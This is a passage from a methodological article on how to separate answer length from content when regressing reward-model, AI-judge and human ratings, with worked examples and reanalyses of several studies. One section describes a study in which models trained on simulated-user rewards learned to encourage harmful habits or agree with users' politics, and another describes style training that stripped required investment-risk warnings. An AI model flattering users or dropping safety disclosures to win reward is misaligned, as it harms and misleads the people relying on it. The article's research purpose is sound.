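| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

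In the last row, answers contain little padding, so length is a better measure of completeness than the researcher's own variable and gets four times the coefficient. Collinearity does matter here, because it makes the bias from noise larger. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, prove a general version of this for linear regressions:

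$$\text{bias} = \gamma \cdot \text{variance of the noise} \cdot \frac{\text{slope of the exposure on the noisy control}}{\text{variance of the exposure that the control leaves unexplained}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of the true confounder on the outcome. With length as the exposure and both variances equal to 1, the formula gives $1 \times 1 \times 0.5/1.5$, or 1/3 again. When length follows completeness more closely, the denominator shrinks and the bias grows.

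If the reward model does respond to length, the length coefficient is the true effect plus the bias. A reward model that added 0.20 per unit of length would get a coefficient of 0.53, and one that subtracted 1/3 per unit would get a coefficient of zero. A developer would conclude that the second model was neutral and might add a length penalty on top of the one it already has.

### When an AI judge measures completeness

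Researchers increasingly ask language models to rate qualities such as completeness and then use those ratings as controls. *Regression with Many Generated Controls* (2026) warns that these ratings may be noisy and depend on the model, prompt or persona that produced them. The formulas above also assume that the noise is unrelated to length, which would be false if an AI judge favoured long answers.

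In the extreme case, the judge counts every word of padding as relevant content. Measured completeness is then $C + P + u$, which is length plus noise. The regression gives measured completeness a coefficient of 0 and length a coefficient of 0.50. A reader would conclude that the reward model rewards length and ignores completeness, when the opposite is true.

Ivey and colleagues found a hint of a milder version of this problem. They examined the 40 cases in which GPT-5.4 disagreed most with human raters about an answer's characteristics. In ten, the answer was a short confirmation, such as "mm-hmm", and GPT-5.4 rated it lower than the humans did on most dimensions. They consider this a possible length bias.

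They also tried to correct their regression for noise with simulation extrapolation, which involves adding more noise to the measures, tracking how the coefficients change and extrapolating back to zero noise. The coefficient for relevance to the research question rose from 0.922 to 1.320, while the coefficient for spontaneity (how far an answer goes beyond the question) fell from 0.093 to 0.002. Length remained statistically significant, but its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.016. So noise in the ratings had probably distorted several of the original coefficients. However, the correction assumes that the errors are random, so it can't remove a shared tendency to rate short answers too low. GPT-5.4 also rated the outcome, so the same tendency could affect both the predictors and the outcome.

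### Length in the PRISM ratings

Chen and colleagues' regression of human ratings illustrates these problems. It uses data from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which up to four language models answered the same opening prompt and a participant rated every answer. The regression covers all 29,347 ratings and includes the twelve text features, along with constants for each conversation, language model and screen position. The conversation constants remove the influence of the prompt and of how generously the participant rates in general. The other constants remove each model's average popularity and any advantage of a particular place on the screen.

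Chen and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, with a standard error of only 0.31, so they had enough data to overcome any collinearity. In later turns, where participants rated two answers from the same model, the coefficient was smaller but still positive, at 1.84.

The measures of quality are much weaker. Seven of the twelve features are text proxies for qualities that participants had been asked about in a survey. For example, the proxy for "factual and informative" counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, leaving out words that start a sentence. The other five, including length, lists and refusals, weren't in the survey.

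Chen and colleagues checked the proxies against participants' own ratings of the answer they had chosen. When the chosen answer scored one standard deviation higher than the alternatives on the proxy for factuality, participants rated it only 0.01 standard deviations more factual and informative. The same difference in length was associated with a rating 0.09 standard deviations higher. When Chen and colleagues used the features of the chosen answer alone, the figures were 0.00 for the proxy and 0.16 for length. In the first comparison, the proxies for helpfulness and safety also did poorly, at 0.01 and −0.01, while those for coherence and for covering several viewpoints did better, at 0.09 and 0.08.

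In terms of the worked example, the proxy for factuality is nearly all noise. If participants were rewarding informative answers, most of that reward would appear in the length coefficient, so the 5.56 points could be largely a reward for content.

But the same figures would appear if participants took length as a sign of substance and rated longer answers higher, whether or not the extra sentences contained any facts. Participants also rated factuality after the conversation had ended, and only for the answer they had chosen, so their liking for that answer may have affected how factual they thought it was.

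Some of Chen and colleagues' other results make it plausible that longer answers were really better. The median answer had only 57 words, so an extra sentence would often have added something. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. The effect of length was also 1.38 points larger for each standard deviation of prompt length, and 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. A good answer may need more words in these cases. None of this rules out a bias, because someone who mistakes length for substance would also ask for more detail.

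The length coefficient also varied widely around its average, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points across participants, so some people may value an extra paragraph that others find a nuisance. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight.

Researchers would need a better measure of content to find out how much of the length coefficient reflects it. Chen and colleagues suggest having people annotate the answers without seeing the ratings. If adding an accurate measure of correct, relevant content brought the length coefficient close to zero, a bias towards wordiness would be hard to defend as the main explanation. We could conclude very little from a small drop after adding a poor measure.

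### Shared variance and the order of entry

Instead of comparing coefficients, researchers often compare how much each group of features adds to $R^2$. In the PRISM regression, it rose from 0.195 with the constants alone to 0.226 with the text proxies, 0.231 with the other five features and 0.256 with both groups. The total gain of 0.061 splits into three parts:

| Part of the added $R^2$ | Calculation | Value |
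|---|---|---|
| Only the text proxies explain it | 0.256 − 0.231 | 0.025 |
| Only the other features explain it | 0.256 − 0.226 | 0.030 |
| Either group could explain it | 0.031 + 0.036 − 0.061 | 0.006 |

The shared part goes to whichever group enters the regression first. The text proxies get 0.031 if they enter first and 0.025 if second, and the other features get 0.036 if first and 0.030 if second. The order makes little difference here because the groups barely overlap.

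A small shared part of $R^2$ can mean that quality is poorly measured, so it does not show that length and quality are nearly separate in these ratings. In the worked example, true completeness accounts for all of the variance that length explains. The shared part is 0.50 with a perfect measure of completeness, but it falls to 0.33 when the measurement noise has variance 1, to 0.14 at variance 4 and to 0.04 at variance 19.

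The constants for models and positions also entered the regression before the text features. Some language models write longer and more complete answers than others, so part of the 0.195 may reflect length, completeness or both, but the four $R^2$ values aren't enough to determine how much.

The order in which variables enter the regression could matter more in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026). They trained eleven language models with rewards from an AI judge that simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for a harmful habit or agreement with their political views. A different AI judge scored each response for harm, measured as how strongly it gave that encouragement or agreement. For 15,636 responses to such users, they regressed the reward on the harm score and then added text features such as refusals, words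 of caution and questions, with length as a control.

| Setting | $R^2$, harm score alone | $R^2$, harm score and text features |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about starting a harmful habit | 0.291 | 0.477 |
| Therapy conversations | 0.054 | 0.241 |
| Political questions | 0.652 | 0.698 |

In the first setting, the harm score gets 61% of the explained variance because it enters first. A refusal lowers the reward from these users and makes a response less harmful, so the harm score and the refusal feature explain some of the same variation. Entering the text features first would therefore probably reduce the harm score's share. The regression can't show which order is right. Refusals could arguably enter first because they help determine how harmful a response is, or harm could because it is what the study is about.

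The text features may also pick up harm that the harm score missed, just as length picked up completeness. But noise in the harm score can't easily explain why the features add 0.186 for advice and only about 0.05 for political questions, because the harm judge's ranking agreed with human annotators equally well in both settings, with a correlation of 0.849 on samples of 50 responses.

Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the models may have produced safer responses in the therapy setting. A feature that hardly varies can't explain much variance, however strongly the reward depends on it, so the 0.054 for therapy also doesn't show that harm had no effect on the judge's rewards.

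### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the choice of order by giving each feature its average contribution across every order in which the features could enter. For the PRISM regression, the text proxies get 0.028, the average of 0.031 and 0.025, and the other features get 0.033. These add up to 0.061, with no shared part left over.

This division is even-handed, but it doesn't measure effects. Suppose the researcher in the worked example has a perfect measure of completeness. Completeness alone gives an $R^2$ of 1, length alone gives 0.50, and both together give 1. Length adds 0.50 to $R^2$ if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so it gets 25% of the credit even though its coefficient is zero. With the original noisy measure, length and completeness get 50% each.

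SHAP, a widely used method, applies the same idea to individual predictions. It starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that and a particular prediction among the features:

$$\hat{y}_i = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to prediction $i$. Calculating the contributions requires predicting the score when some features are unknown, and there is more than one way to do that.

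If an answer has one unit of completeness and one unit of padding, and completeness is measured perfectly, its score is 1 and its length is 2. The conditional version of SHAP estimates unknown features from the known ones. Given a length of 2, the expected completeness is 1, so length gets full credit for the score if it is added before completeness and none if it is added after. Its average credit over the two orders is 0.50. Another version fills in unknown features from randomly chosen other answers, ignoring the correlation between length and completeness, and gives length no credit. Two researchers could therefore report quite different importance for length in the same reward model.

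Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use what they describe as conditional SHAP values. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of PRISM, so that each pair of answers was missing from the training data of some copies. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from dozens of features, the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person preferred. For pairs the reward model hadn't seen, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.52.

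Verhoeven and colleagues also measured how much each block of features could explain by itself. For unseen pairs, these separate $R^2$ values add up to 1.10, more than twice the total, so the blocks overlap heavily. The complexity block, which includes length, explained 0.00 by itself but had the second-largest average SHAP value (0.36), behind the identity of the models that wrote the answers (0.44). This can happen if a block helps only in combination with others, although a poorly fitted separate network could produce the same result. Either way, a reader's conclusion about the importance of length would depend on which measure they used.

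Three features in the complexity block measure length. The number of distinct dictionary words had an average SHAP value of 0.16, and the numbers of tokens and sentences had 0.07 each. Repetition adds tokens but few new dictionary words, so the larger value for distinct words might suggest that the reward model responds to content more than to padding. But the three measures are so similar that the split of SHAP values between them is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

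Counting length several times can also change its total share of the explained variance. If the researcher in the noisy example entered length twice, each copy would get less credit than the single variable did, but together they would get 58% instead of 50%. Verhoeven and colleagues add up the SHAP values within each block. This stops length from looking unimportant just because they counted it three ways, but it doesn't correct for the larger total share that repeated counting can produce. They caution that their results are associations, not causal estimates, and that establishing what a reward model responds to would require controlled edits to its internal representations.

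## Other ways to specify the regression

An analyst who has only finished responses and their scores can't edit the responses, but can choose what the regression compares. The options differ mainly in how they treat the part of the score that content and length could both explain. In the padding example, completeness has a total effect of 1.3, and a regression that includes both variables gives coefficients of 1.2 for completeness and 0.1 for length. Other specifications give different estimates from the same responses.

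### No length term, or length added last

The simplest option leaves length out:

$$s = \alpha + \beta C + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the score and $C$ is completeness or another content feature. The coefficient on $C$ shows how much higher more complete answers score when length is not held fixed. It equals the total effect, 1.3 in the example, if nothing else influences both content and score. A wordy style can violate this assumption, as it did when lists had a coefficient of 0.25 even though the reward model did not reward them.

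The analyst can also run that regression first and then add length in a second step:

$$s = \alpha' + \beta' C + \lambda L + \varepsilon'$$

The analyst reports the content coefficient from the first step (1.3) and the length coefficient from the second (0.1). The second coefficient shows whether length predicts anything that content doesn't. This approach assumes that content accounts for whatever the two variables share, and that the analyst has measured content well. If the content measure is noisy, length will appear to affect the scores even if the reward model doesn't use it.

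### Excess length

Excess length is an answer's length minus the length its content predicts. The analyst regresses length on content, which gives $L = a + \delta C + E$, and uses the remainder $E$ in place of $L$. Substituting this into the second-step regression shows what changes:

$$\beta' C + \lambda L = \lambda a + (\beta' + \lambda\delta)\,C + \lambda E$$

Excess length has the same coefficient, $\lambda$, as length had. The content coefficient rises from $\beta'$ to $\beta' + \lambda\delta$, its value in the regression without length. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1, so the coefficient on completeness goes from 1.2 back to 1.3. With several content features, each coefficient changes by $\lambda$ times that feature's slope in the regression that predicts length.

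Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, demonstrated this with data on sentence reading times. The number of new people or things a sentence introduces, called new arguments, had a correlation of 0.696 with its word count. When the regression included word count, the effect of new arguments was no longer significant. When it included excess word count instead, the effect returned to 1.512 seconds per new argument, the same as in a regression without any word count. Wurm and Fisicaro stress that using excess word count "controls for nothing", although many psycholinguists had used it as a stricter test.

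The standard error can also mislead. Adding excess word count to a regression with new arguments as the only variable lowered it from 0.477 to 0.305, which made the effect look more certain. The two regressions always produce the same coefficient from the same data, so the estimate can't be more precise in one than in the other. An analyst who reports the total effect of content should take its standard error from the regression without length.

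Excess length is still useful for presenting results when content determines the shared part. If completeness is measured perfectly, excess length in the example is padding, and 0.1 is the effect of adding one unit of padding. The method fails when length is a proxy for a common cause. In the wordy-style example, replacing length with excess length would bring back the false coefficient of 0.25 on lists.

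An analyst could also do the reverse and subtract from completeness the part that length predicts. The coefficient on completeness would stay at 1.2, and the coefficient on length would be 0.7, the same as when length is the only variable. All these regressions predict every score equally well, so comparing their fit can't show whether the shared part should be attributed to length or completeness.

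### Content per word

Dividing content by length gives a measure of density:

$$s = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{C}{L} + \varepsilon$$

Regressing the score on the ratio of content to words tests whether a reward model or AI judge gives higher scores to dense writing. This specification assumes that only the ratio matters, so an answer with twice the content in twice the words should get the same score.

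That assumption fits the ibuprofen answers poorly. Suppose answer A makes four relevant points in 80 words, or 5 per 100 words. The warning adds two points and 50 words, which lowers the density to 4.6 per 100 words. The score rises by 0.84 under the invented coefficients, so in a regression on density, a useful addition would count as evidence that the reward model gives denser answers lower scores.

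Since $\ln(C/L) = \ln C - \ln L$, a regression on log density forces the coefficients on log content and log length to be equal and opposite. The analyst can test this assumption by entering $\ln C$ and $\ln L$ separately.

Ratios can also make the length coefficient harder to interpret when length is in the same regression. Chen and colleagues' proxy for factual content, for example, is a count per 100 words. An answer with ten facts in 200 words has the same density as one with five facts in 100 words, so only the length term can account for the five extra facts. Part of their length coefficient may therefore be a reward for the amount of information, even if the proxy measured density perfectly.

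### Curves and prompt types

A straight line assumes that the hundredth extra word is worth as much as the first. Two common alternatives are

$$s = \alpha + \beta C + \lambda \ln L + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = \alpha + \beta C + \lambda_1 L + \lambda_2 L^2 + \varepsilon.$$

The logarithm adds $0.69\lambda$ to the score for each doubling of length. The squared term allows the score to rise and then fall, which a logarithmic curve cannot do. Hu and colleagues' win rates followed this pattern, peaking at around 700 words. Both versions estimate how the value of extra words changes as answers get longer, and both assume that the chosen curve has roughly the right shape.

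Assuming the wrong shape for the relationship between length and reward can also distort the content coefficient. Suppose a reward model's scores depend only on length and level off for long answers. Completeness probably levels off too, because a question has only so much relevant content. A regression that fits a straight line for length would then give completeness a positive coefficient, even though it has no effect on the scores. Sorting answers into length bins avoids choosing a curve but needs more data.

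Length may also be worth more for some prompts than for others. Let $T$ be 1 for prompts that ask for a plan or a comparison and 0 for simple factual questions:

$$s = \alpha + \beta C + \lambda L + \mu T + \kappa\,(L \times T) + \varepsilon$$

The length coefficient is $\lambda$ for factual questions and $\lambda + \kappa$ for the others. The analyst has to classify the prompts without looking at the answers, since a category such as "prompts that got long answers" would depend on length. Each category also needs both shorter and longer answers. A positive $\kappa$ is some evidence, though not proof, that the extra words are useful, because a pure bias toward wordiness would probably not appear only on questions that need long answers.

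### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A separate constant for each prompt, $\alpha_i$, makes the regression compare each answer with the average answer to that prompt:

$$s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i = \beta\,(C_{ij} - \bar{C}_i) + \lambda\,(L_{ij} - \bar{L}_i) + (\varepsilon_{ij} - \bar{\varepsilon}_i)$$

This specification shows how better-scored and worse-scored answers to the same question differ. The prompt constants remove the influence of the prompt but not differences between the answers, such as completeness.

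*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly careful comparison of this kind. Eight language models answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice, and the same models then ranked all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, after controlling for the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 points higher on the judges' marking scheme.

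With eight answers, an answer can move at most seven places, so 1.31 places is a big difference. Controlling for which model wrote each answer rules out one explanation, that better models write more. The estimate comes from questions where a model's answer was longer, relative to the other models' answers, than it usually is.

But a model may write more than usual because it has more relevant information to include. The judges were also told to score completeness, the quality of sources and how easily a reader could verify the answer, all of which require words. So some of the 1.31 places may reflect qualities the judges were supposed to reward. A measure of relevant clinical content would help to separate this from length bias, as would ratings by physicians, which Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished collecting.

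They also tested whether length changes how much a judge favours its own answers. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places better than the other judges did. Doubling an answer's length reduced this self-preference by 0.54 places for single questions but increased it by 0.24 to 0.33 places in simulated consultations. A regression that pooled the two tasks without an interaction would hide this reversal.

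### Matching on length

Matching pairs answers from two groups that have nearly the same length, and averages the differences in score over the $M$ pairs:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(s_{1m} - s_{0m}), \qquad |L_{1m} - L_{0m}| \le k$$

The limit $k$ on the difference in length between matched answers might be 20 or 100 words. Matching addresses the same question as a length control but needs no assumption about the shape of the curve relating length to reward. It also lets the analyst see how much data is missing by counting the answers that have no match. The result applies only to the matched answers.

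Matching doesn't avoid the collider problem. In the padding example, the three answers of equal length were perfectly matched, but the estimated effect of completeness was still 1.2 instead of its direct effect of 1.0. An analyst who wants a direct effect must assume that the rest of the text doesn't matter.

Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) used both matching and a length control in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*. They had language models write case descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. In the full condition, the model received a patient's details and a diagram of how the parts of the disorder, such as memories and a sense of threat, drive each other. In the comparison condition, it received only demographic details. An AI judge recorded which parts appeared in each description and rated its quality.

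The full descriptions averaged 753 words and the others 682, so Oren and colleagues matched descriptions of the same patient by length, leaving a median difference of 16 words. The full descriptions still conveyed patients' coping strategies better, by 0.72 standard deviations, and their negative beliefs, by 0.53. However, their advantage in conveying the sense of threat fell from 0.27 standard deviations to 0.03.

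The matching may also have introduced a difference in which model wrote each description. The 4,935 pairs, about ten per patient, came from ten writing models. One model's full descriptions were 53% longer than its basic ones, so it could hardly have supplied many pairs of similar length by itself. Many pairs probably compared one model's full description with another model's basic one, so some of the remaining gap could reflect differences in the models' writing quality. Requiring both descriptions in a pair to come from the same model would fix this but leave fewer pairs.

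### What "percent retained" measures

Oren and colleagues also regressed each rating on the condition, with and without the logarithm of word count, and reported the percentage of the effect that remained when they included it. In the next table, the first four rows are the AI judge's findings on whether a part of the disorder was present. The last two are ratings from 1 to 3.

| Item | Effect without length | Effect with length | Difference | Retained |
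|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative beliefs | 0.332 | 0.311 | 0.021 | 93.7% |
| Coping strategies | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.033 | 92.4% |
| Memory | 0.176 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 67.6% |
| Sense of threat | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 34.9% |
| Narrative quality | 0.411 | 0.340 | 0.071 | 82.9% |
| Importance | 0.281 | 0.206 | 0.075 | 73.2% |

They argue that the large drop for threat reflects mediation, not confounding. When the diagram calls for a sense of threat, the model describes it in richer detail, which takes more words, and removing those words would also remove the threat.

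They are right that length isn't a confounder here, since it can't have affected which descriptions used the diagram. But their explanation also gives reason to doubt that length is a mediator. If the judge finds a sense of threat because the text describes one, describing it raises both the score and the word count. The 65% of the effect that disappears when length is controlled for is then mostly an effect of content that also adds words.

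The percentages also depend heavily on the size of the original effect. The estimate for memory shrank more than the one for threat (0.057 against 0.048), yet it retained about twice the percentage because the original effect was larger. For relevance, the estimate went from −0.002 to −0.023, which would be more than 1,000% retained, and Oren and colleagues sensibly left that cell blank.

A deeper problem arises when something unmeasured affects both length and score. In the padding example, 0.3 of the total effect of 1.3 runs through length, so the correct percentage retained is 77%. The next table varies only how much the reward model directly adds or deducts per unit of padding or other unmeasured text.

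| Direct value of unmeasured text | Completeness without length | Completeness with length | Retained | True share not through length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 115% | 77% |
| −0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 92% | 77% |
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 77% | 77% |
| +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 38% | 77% |

Only the third row is right, because there the unmeasured text affects the score only by making the answer longer.

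In a linear regression the drop is proportional to the length coefficient, so any bias in that coefficient also biases the percentage of the effect that remains. Oren and colleagues did not include a constant for each of the ten writing models, so if some models write both longer and better descriptions, the length coefficient is too large. If half of the coefficient came from such differences, the drop for threat would be 0.024 instead of 0.048, and 67% of the effect would remain instead of 35%.

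### A second scorer

If one scorer favours long answers, an analyst can check whether the same effect appears with a scorer that doesn't. *Detection != Reliable Control* did this for the experiment in which removing empathy directions from a Gemma model shortened its average answer from 100 words to 66. GPT-4o rated empathy from 1 to 7, and a separate classifier gave scores from 0 to 2. The table shows the estimated change in each score.

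| Controls | GPT-4o, cognitive empathy | GPT-4o, emotional warmth | Classifier, cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.404 | −0.240 | −0.199 |
| Length | −0.173 | −0.073 | −0.292 |
| Length and prompt | −0.133 | −0.003 | −0.193 |

With both controls, the drop in cognitive empathy retained 33% of its original size when scored by GPT-4o and 97% when scored by the classifier, although both scored the same intervention. So the percentage depends on the scorer as well as on how the text changed. With length as the only control, the drop scored by the classifier grew to 147% of its original size, so this percentage can't be a share of the original drop.

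The classifier is a useful second measure because it reads only the first 64 tokens of an answer, or roughly 50 words, so it read about the same amount of text from a typical answer before and after the intervention. This is arguably a better comparison than holding total length fixed, since it doesn't select answers by how long they turned out. However, the classifier misses any empathy expressed later in an answer.

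The classifier's scores may not be independent of length. They fell by about 0.003 for each extra word, which wasn't statistically significant, but over 34 words that adds up to 0.10, half the size of the effect. The intervention also shortened nearly every answer, so the data contain few comparisons at equal length. When *Detection != Reliable Control* averaged the answers for each prompt and adjusted for the difference in length, the classifier's scores dropped by 0.22 (p = 0.06).

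The classifier's result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's preference for longer responses explains the whole result, but it can't show how much of the drop in GPT-4o's scores was due to length. The two scorers may also measure different things as cognitive empathy.

Human experts can serve as second scorers too. Two experts read a sample of the case descriptions and found a sense of threat in 86% of the full ones and 19% of the basic ones. The AI judge found a gap of only about 7 percentage points across the whole set. Because the judge missed most of the difference, it matters much less whether length explains 65% of the gap it did find.

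### How strong would the unmeasured variable have to be?

An analyst who can't measure completeness can still calculate how much it would have to matter to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a formula that needs only the coefficient's t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom, which are the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients:

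$$\mathrm{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{df}}}$$

If length is the exposure, an unmeasured variable that explains a share RV (the robustness value) of the remaining variation in both length and score could reduce the length coefficient to zero. The remaining variation is what the other variables in the regression leave unexplained, and for the score those variables include length.

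Chen and colleagues' estimate of 5.56 rating points for length has a standard error of 0.31, so its t-value is about 18. With a constant for each conversation, the regression has roughly 21,000 degrees of freedom. If 0.31 is an ordinary standard error, $f$ is 0.124 and the robustness value is about 12%.

Explaining 12% of the remaining variation in ratings would raise $R^2$ by about 0.09, more than the 0.061 that all twelve text features together added. The length coefficient therefore looks fairly secure.

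However, completeness needn't be equally related to length and ratings. The coefficient reaches zero whenever

$$R^2_{\text{score}} \times \frac{R^2_{\text{length}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{length}}} = f^2,$$

where the two $R^2$ values are the shares of the remaining variation that the unmeasured variable explains. Completeness could easily explain 40% of the remaining variation in length. It would then have to explain only 2.3% of the remaining variation in ratings, which would add less than 0.02 to $R^2$. An accurate measure of completeness might well do that, so this regression is weak evidence that people reward length for its own sake.

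More responses wouldn't make the estimate more robust. The t-value and the denominator of $f$ both grow with the square root of the sample size, so $f$ stays about the same. Cinelli and Hazlett describe this kind of robustness as depending on how much variation the exposure uniquely explains, regardless of its p-value.

The calculation doesn't show how strong the unmeasured variable is. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing it with a measured one, for instance by asking what would happen if completeness mattered twice as much as relevance. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that the bias from observed variables may be a poor guide to the bias from unobserved ones. The comparison could be badly misleading here, because a noisy proxy for relevance makes relevance look weaker than it is. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that several older methods give wrong answers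 when the controls correlate with the omitted variable, as measures of relevance and completeness almost certainly do.

*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) derives a separate robustness value for mediated effects. A study that reports a percentage retained could give this value next to it to show how easily an unmeasured cause of both length and score would change the split.

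### Which specification for which question

| Question | Specification | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How much do scores rise when an answer covers more, including the words that takes? | No length term | Nothing unmeasured affects both content and score |
| Does length predict the score beyond content? | Length added last, or excess length | The content measure is accurate |
| Is this content worth more than other uses of the same words? | Content and length together, or matching on length | Comparable answers exist at the same lengths |
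| Does the scorer prefer dense writing? | Content per word | Only the ratio of content to length matters |
| When do extra words stop helping? | Logarithmic or curved length | The curve has the right shape |
| Does the value of length depend on the task? | Length interacted with prompt type | The prompt types don't depend on the answers |
| What separates answers to the same question? | A constant for each prompt | The answers don't differ in other ways that matter |
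| How much of an effect runs through length? | Regressions with and without length, plus a sensitivity analysis | Any unmeasured cause of length and score is weak |

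## Experiments that assign length

Researchers who can generate new responses can put a length target in the prompt. They set the target before the system writes anything, so the difficulty of the question can't influence the target the way it influences the length of an ordinary answer. If a system answers the same prompts under a short and a long target, any systematic difference in score is an effect of the target. Evidence is weaker without such an assignment. For example, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes its length result as an adjusted association because length was not randomised.

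A target changes more than length, however. In the padding example, a unit of relevant content adds 1.3 to the score and a unit of padding adds 0.1. Suppose a longer target makes a system write one more unit of text, and a share $a$ of it is relevant content. The score then changes by

$$1.3a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 1.2a.$$

The result can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3, depending on what the system writes in the extra space. It is a causal effect of the instruction, as are the effects of AlpacaEval's concise and detailed prompts, but it isn't an effect of length alone. The objection that nobody can change a text's length without changing its words applies to experiments too.

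### Risk warnings at four assigned lengths

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows how much the results of a regression and an experiment can differ. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 short Korean answers without the usual lists and headings. On general test prompts, the median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

Style training that didn't mention investment risk made the model warn about it less often. Han used 48 prompts about securities and five disclosure rules based on a Korean industry standard, including requirements to warn that investors may lose their principal and that deposit insurance doesn't apply. Two detectors, one strict and one loose, searched the answers for the required wording. The strict detector found it in 27.6% of cases for the original model and 6.1% for the style-trained model. The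 loose detector found it in 36.4% and 14.0%, respectively. Han estimates the gap at about 22 percentage points with either detector.

Style training may reduce disclosure because shorter answers leave out warnings. Han first tested this explanation by regressing disclosure on model version and the logarithm of length. The coefficient on model version changed sign, so style training seemed to increase disclosure among answers of equal length. Han rejected this result because training affects length, which makes length a post-treatment variable, and conditioning on it had removed too much of the training's effect.

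A fairly small association between length and disclosure is enough to flip the sign. The style-trained model's general answers were about a ninth as long as the original model's, or just over three halvings. In a linear regression, the sign would flip if each doubling of length went with more than about 7 extra points of disclosure. The warnings also add words, as with the sense of threat in the patient descriptions, and in the regression those words are incorrectly treated as a cause of the warnings.

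Han therefore assigned length, using a neutral instruction to set a target of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Han tested the original model, the style-trained model and a third model trained to include the warnings. The prompt set grew to 192 prompts, 160 of which called for at least one warning. No answer reached the software's length limit, so it did not cut off any warnings. The table shows differences from the original model in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the style-trained model.

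| Target, in characters | Style-trained, loose detector | Style-trained, strict detector | Disclosure-trained, strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) | +61.5 |
| 200 | +0.7 (−1.6 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) | +76.5 |
| 400 | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) | +82.1 |
| 800 | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) | +81.9 |

The gap of 22 points is close to zero at the two shorter targets and 3 to 5 points at the two longer ones.

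These comparisons group answers by the target length the model was given, regardless of how long the answers turned out. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. In a drug trial, they compare everyone assigned the drug with everyone assigned the placebo, including patients who never took their pills, because those who take them may differ from those who don't. Similarly, a model may hit a length target more easily on some questions than on others. Comparing only answers that came out at 800 characters would select on actual length, which the training affects. The regression had the same flaw.

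Models given the same length target may still write different amounts. At the 800-character target, the original model's median answer had 1,062 characters and the disclosure-trained model's had 620. If the style-trained model also wrote less than the original, some of the remaining 3 to 5 points could be due to length.

Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the gap but may not be the mediator through which the training caused it. In the experiment, telling the original model to be brief removed warnings. The style training may have worked the same way, by making answers short and leaving less room for warnings. Or it may have taught the model to omit warnings, which would have made its answers shorter. At a target of 100 characters, the two explanations predict much the same result if the original model has already dropped most of its warnings. At 800 characters there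 is more room for warnings, and the gap that remains suggests that the training did something besides shorten answers.

The disclosure-trained model's results also suggest that "most of the gap" may be an overstatement. Disclosure rates cannot exceed 100%, so if this model was 81.9 points ahead of the original at the 800-character target, the original disclosed at most 18.1% of the time. Even a model that never disclosed could have trailed the original by no more than that. In relative terms, style training removed about 78% of the original model's disclosures when length was unrestricted and at least 24% at the 800-character target. The original model's lower rate at that target may come from the length instruction or from the larger set of prompts, since Han used only the first 48 for the 22-point estimate.

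The same model shows that many of the warnings fit in 100 characters. The original model left them out of short answers because it selected other content first. A model that selected content differently would have produced a different "effect of length".

The experiment measures a detector's output, not a reward score, so it concerns the step from length to content. A researcher could study the step from content to reward by giving the same answers to a reward model and comparing its scores at each target. The detectors match word patterns, and on the style-trained model's unrestricted answers, the strict one confirmed only 28 of the 64 disclosures that the loose one found. Han also reports that the stored records aren't enough to confirm which version of the model produced which disclosure answers, so the result needs replication.

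### What else changes when answers get shorter

Han also tried to isolate length in the training examples by cutting long ones at a sentence boundary to match the length of the short ones. The cuts changed content as well as length, because clarifying questions and hedges tend to come late in an answer. The share of examples with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%. Training on the cut examples also didn't make the model's own answers short.

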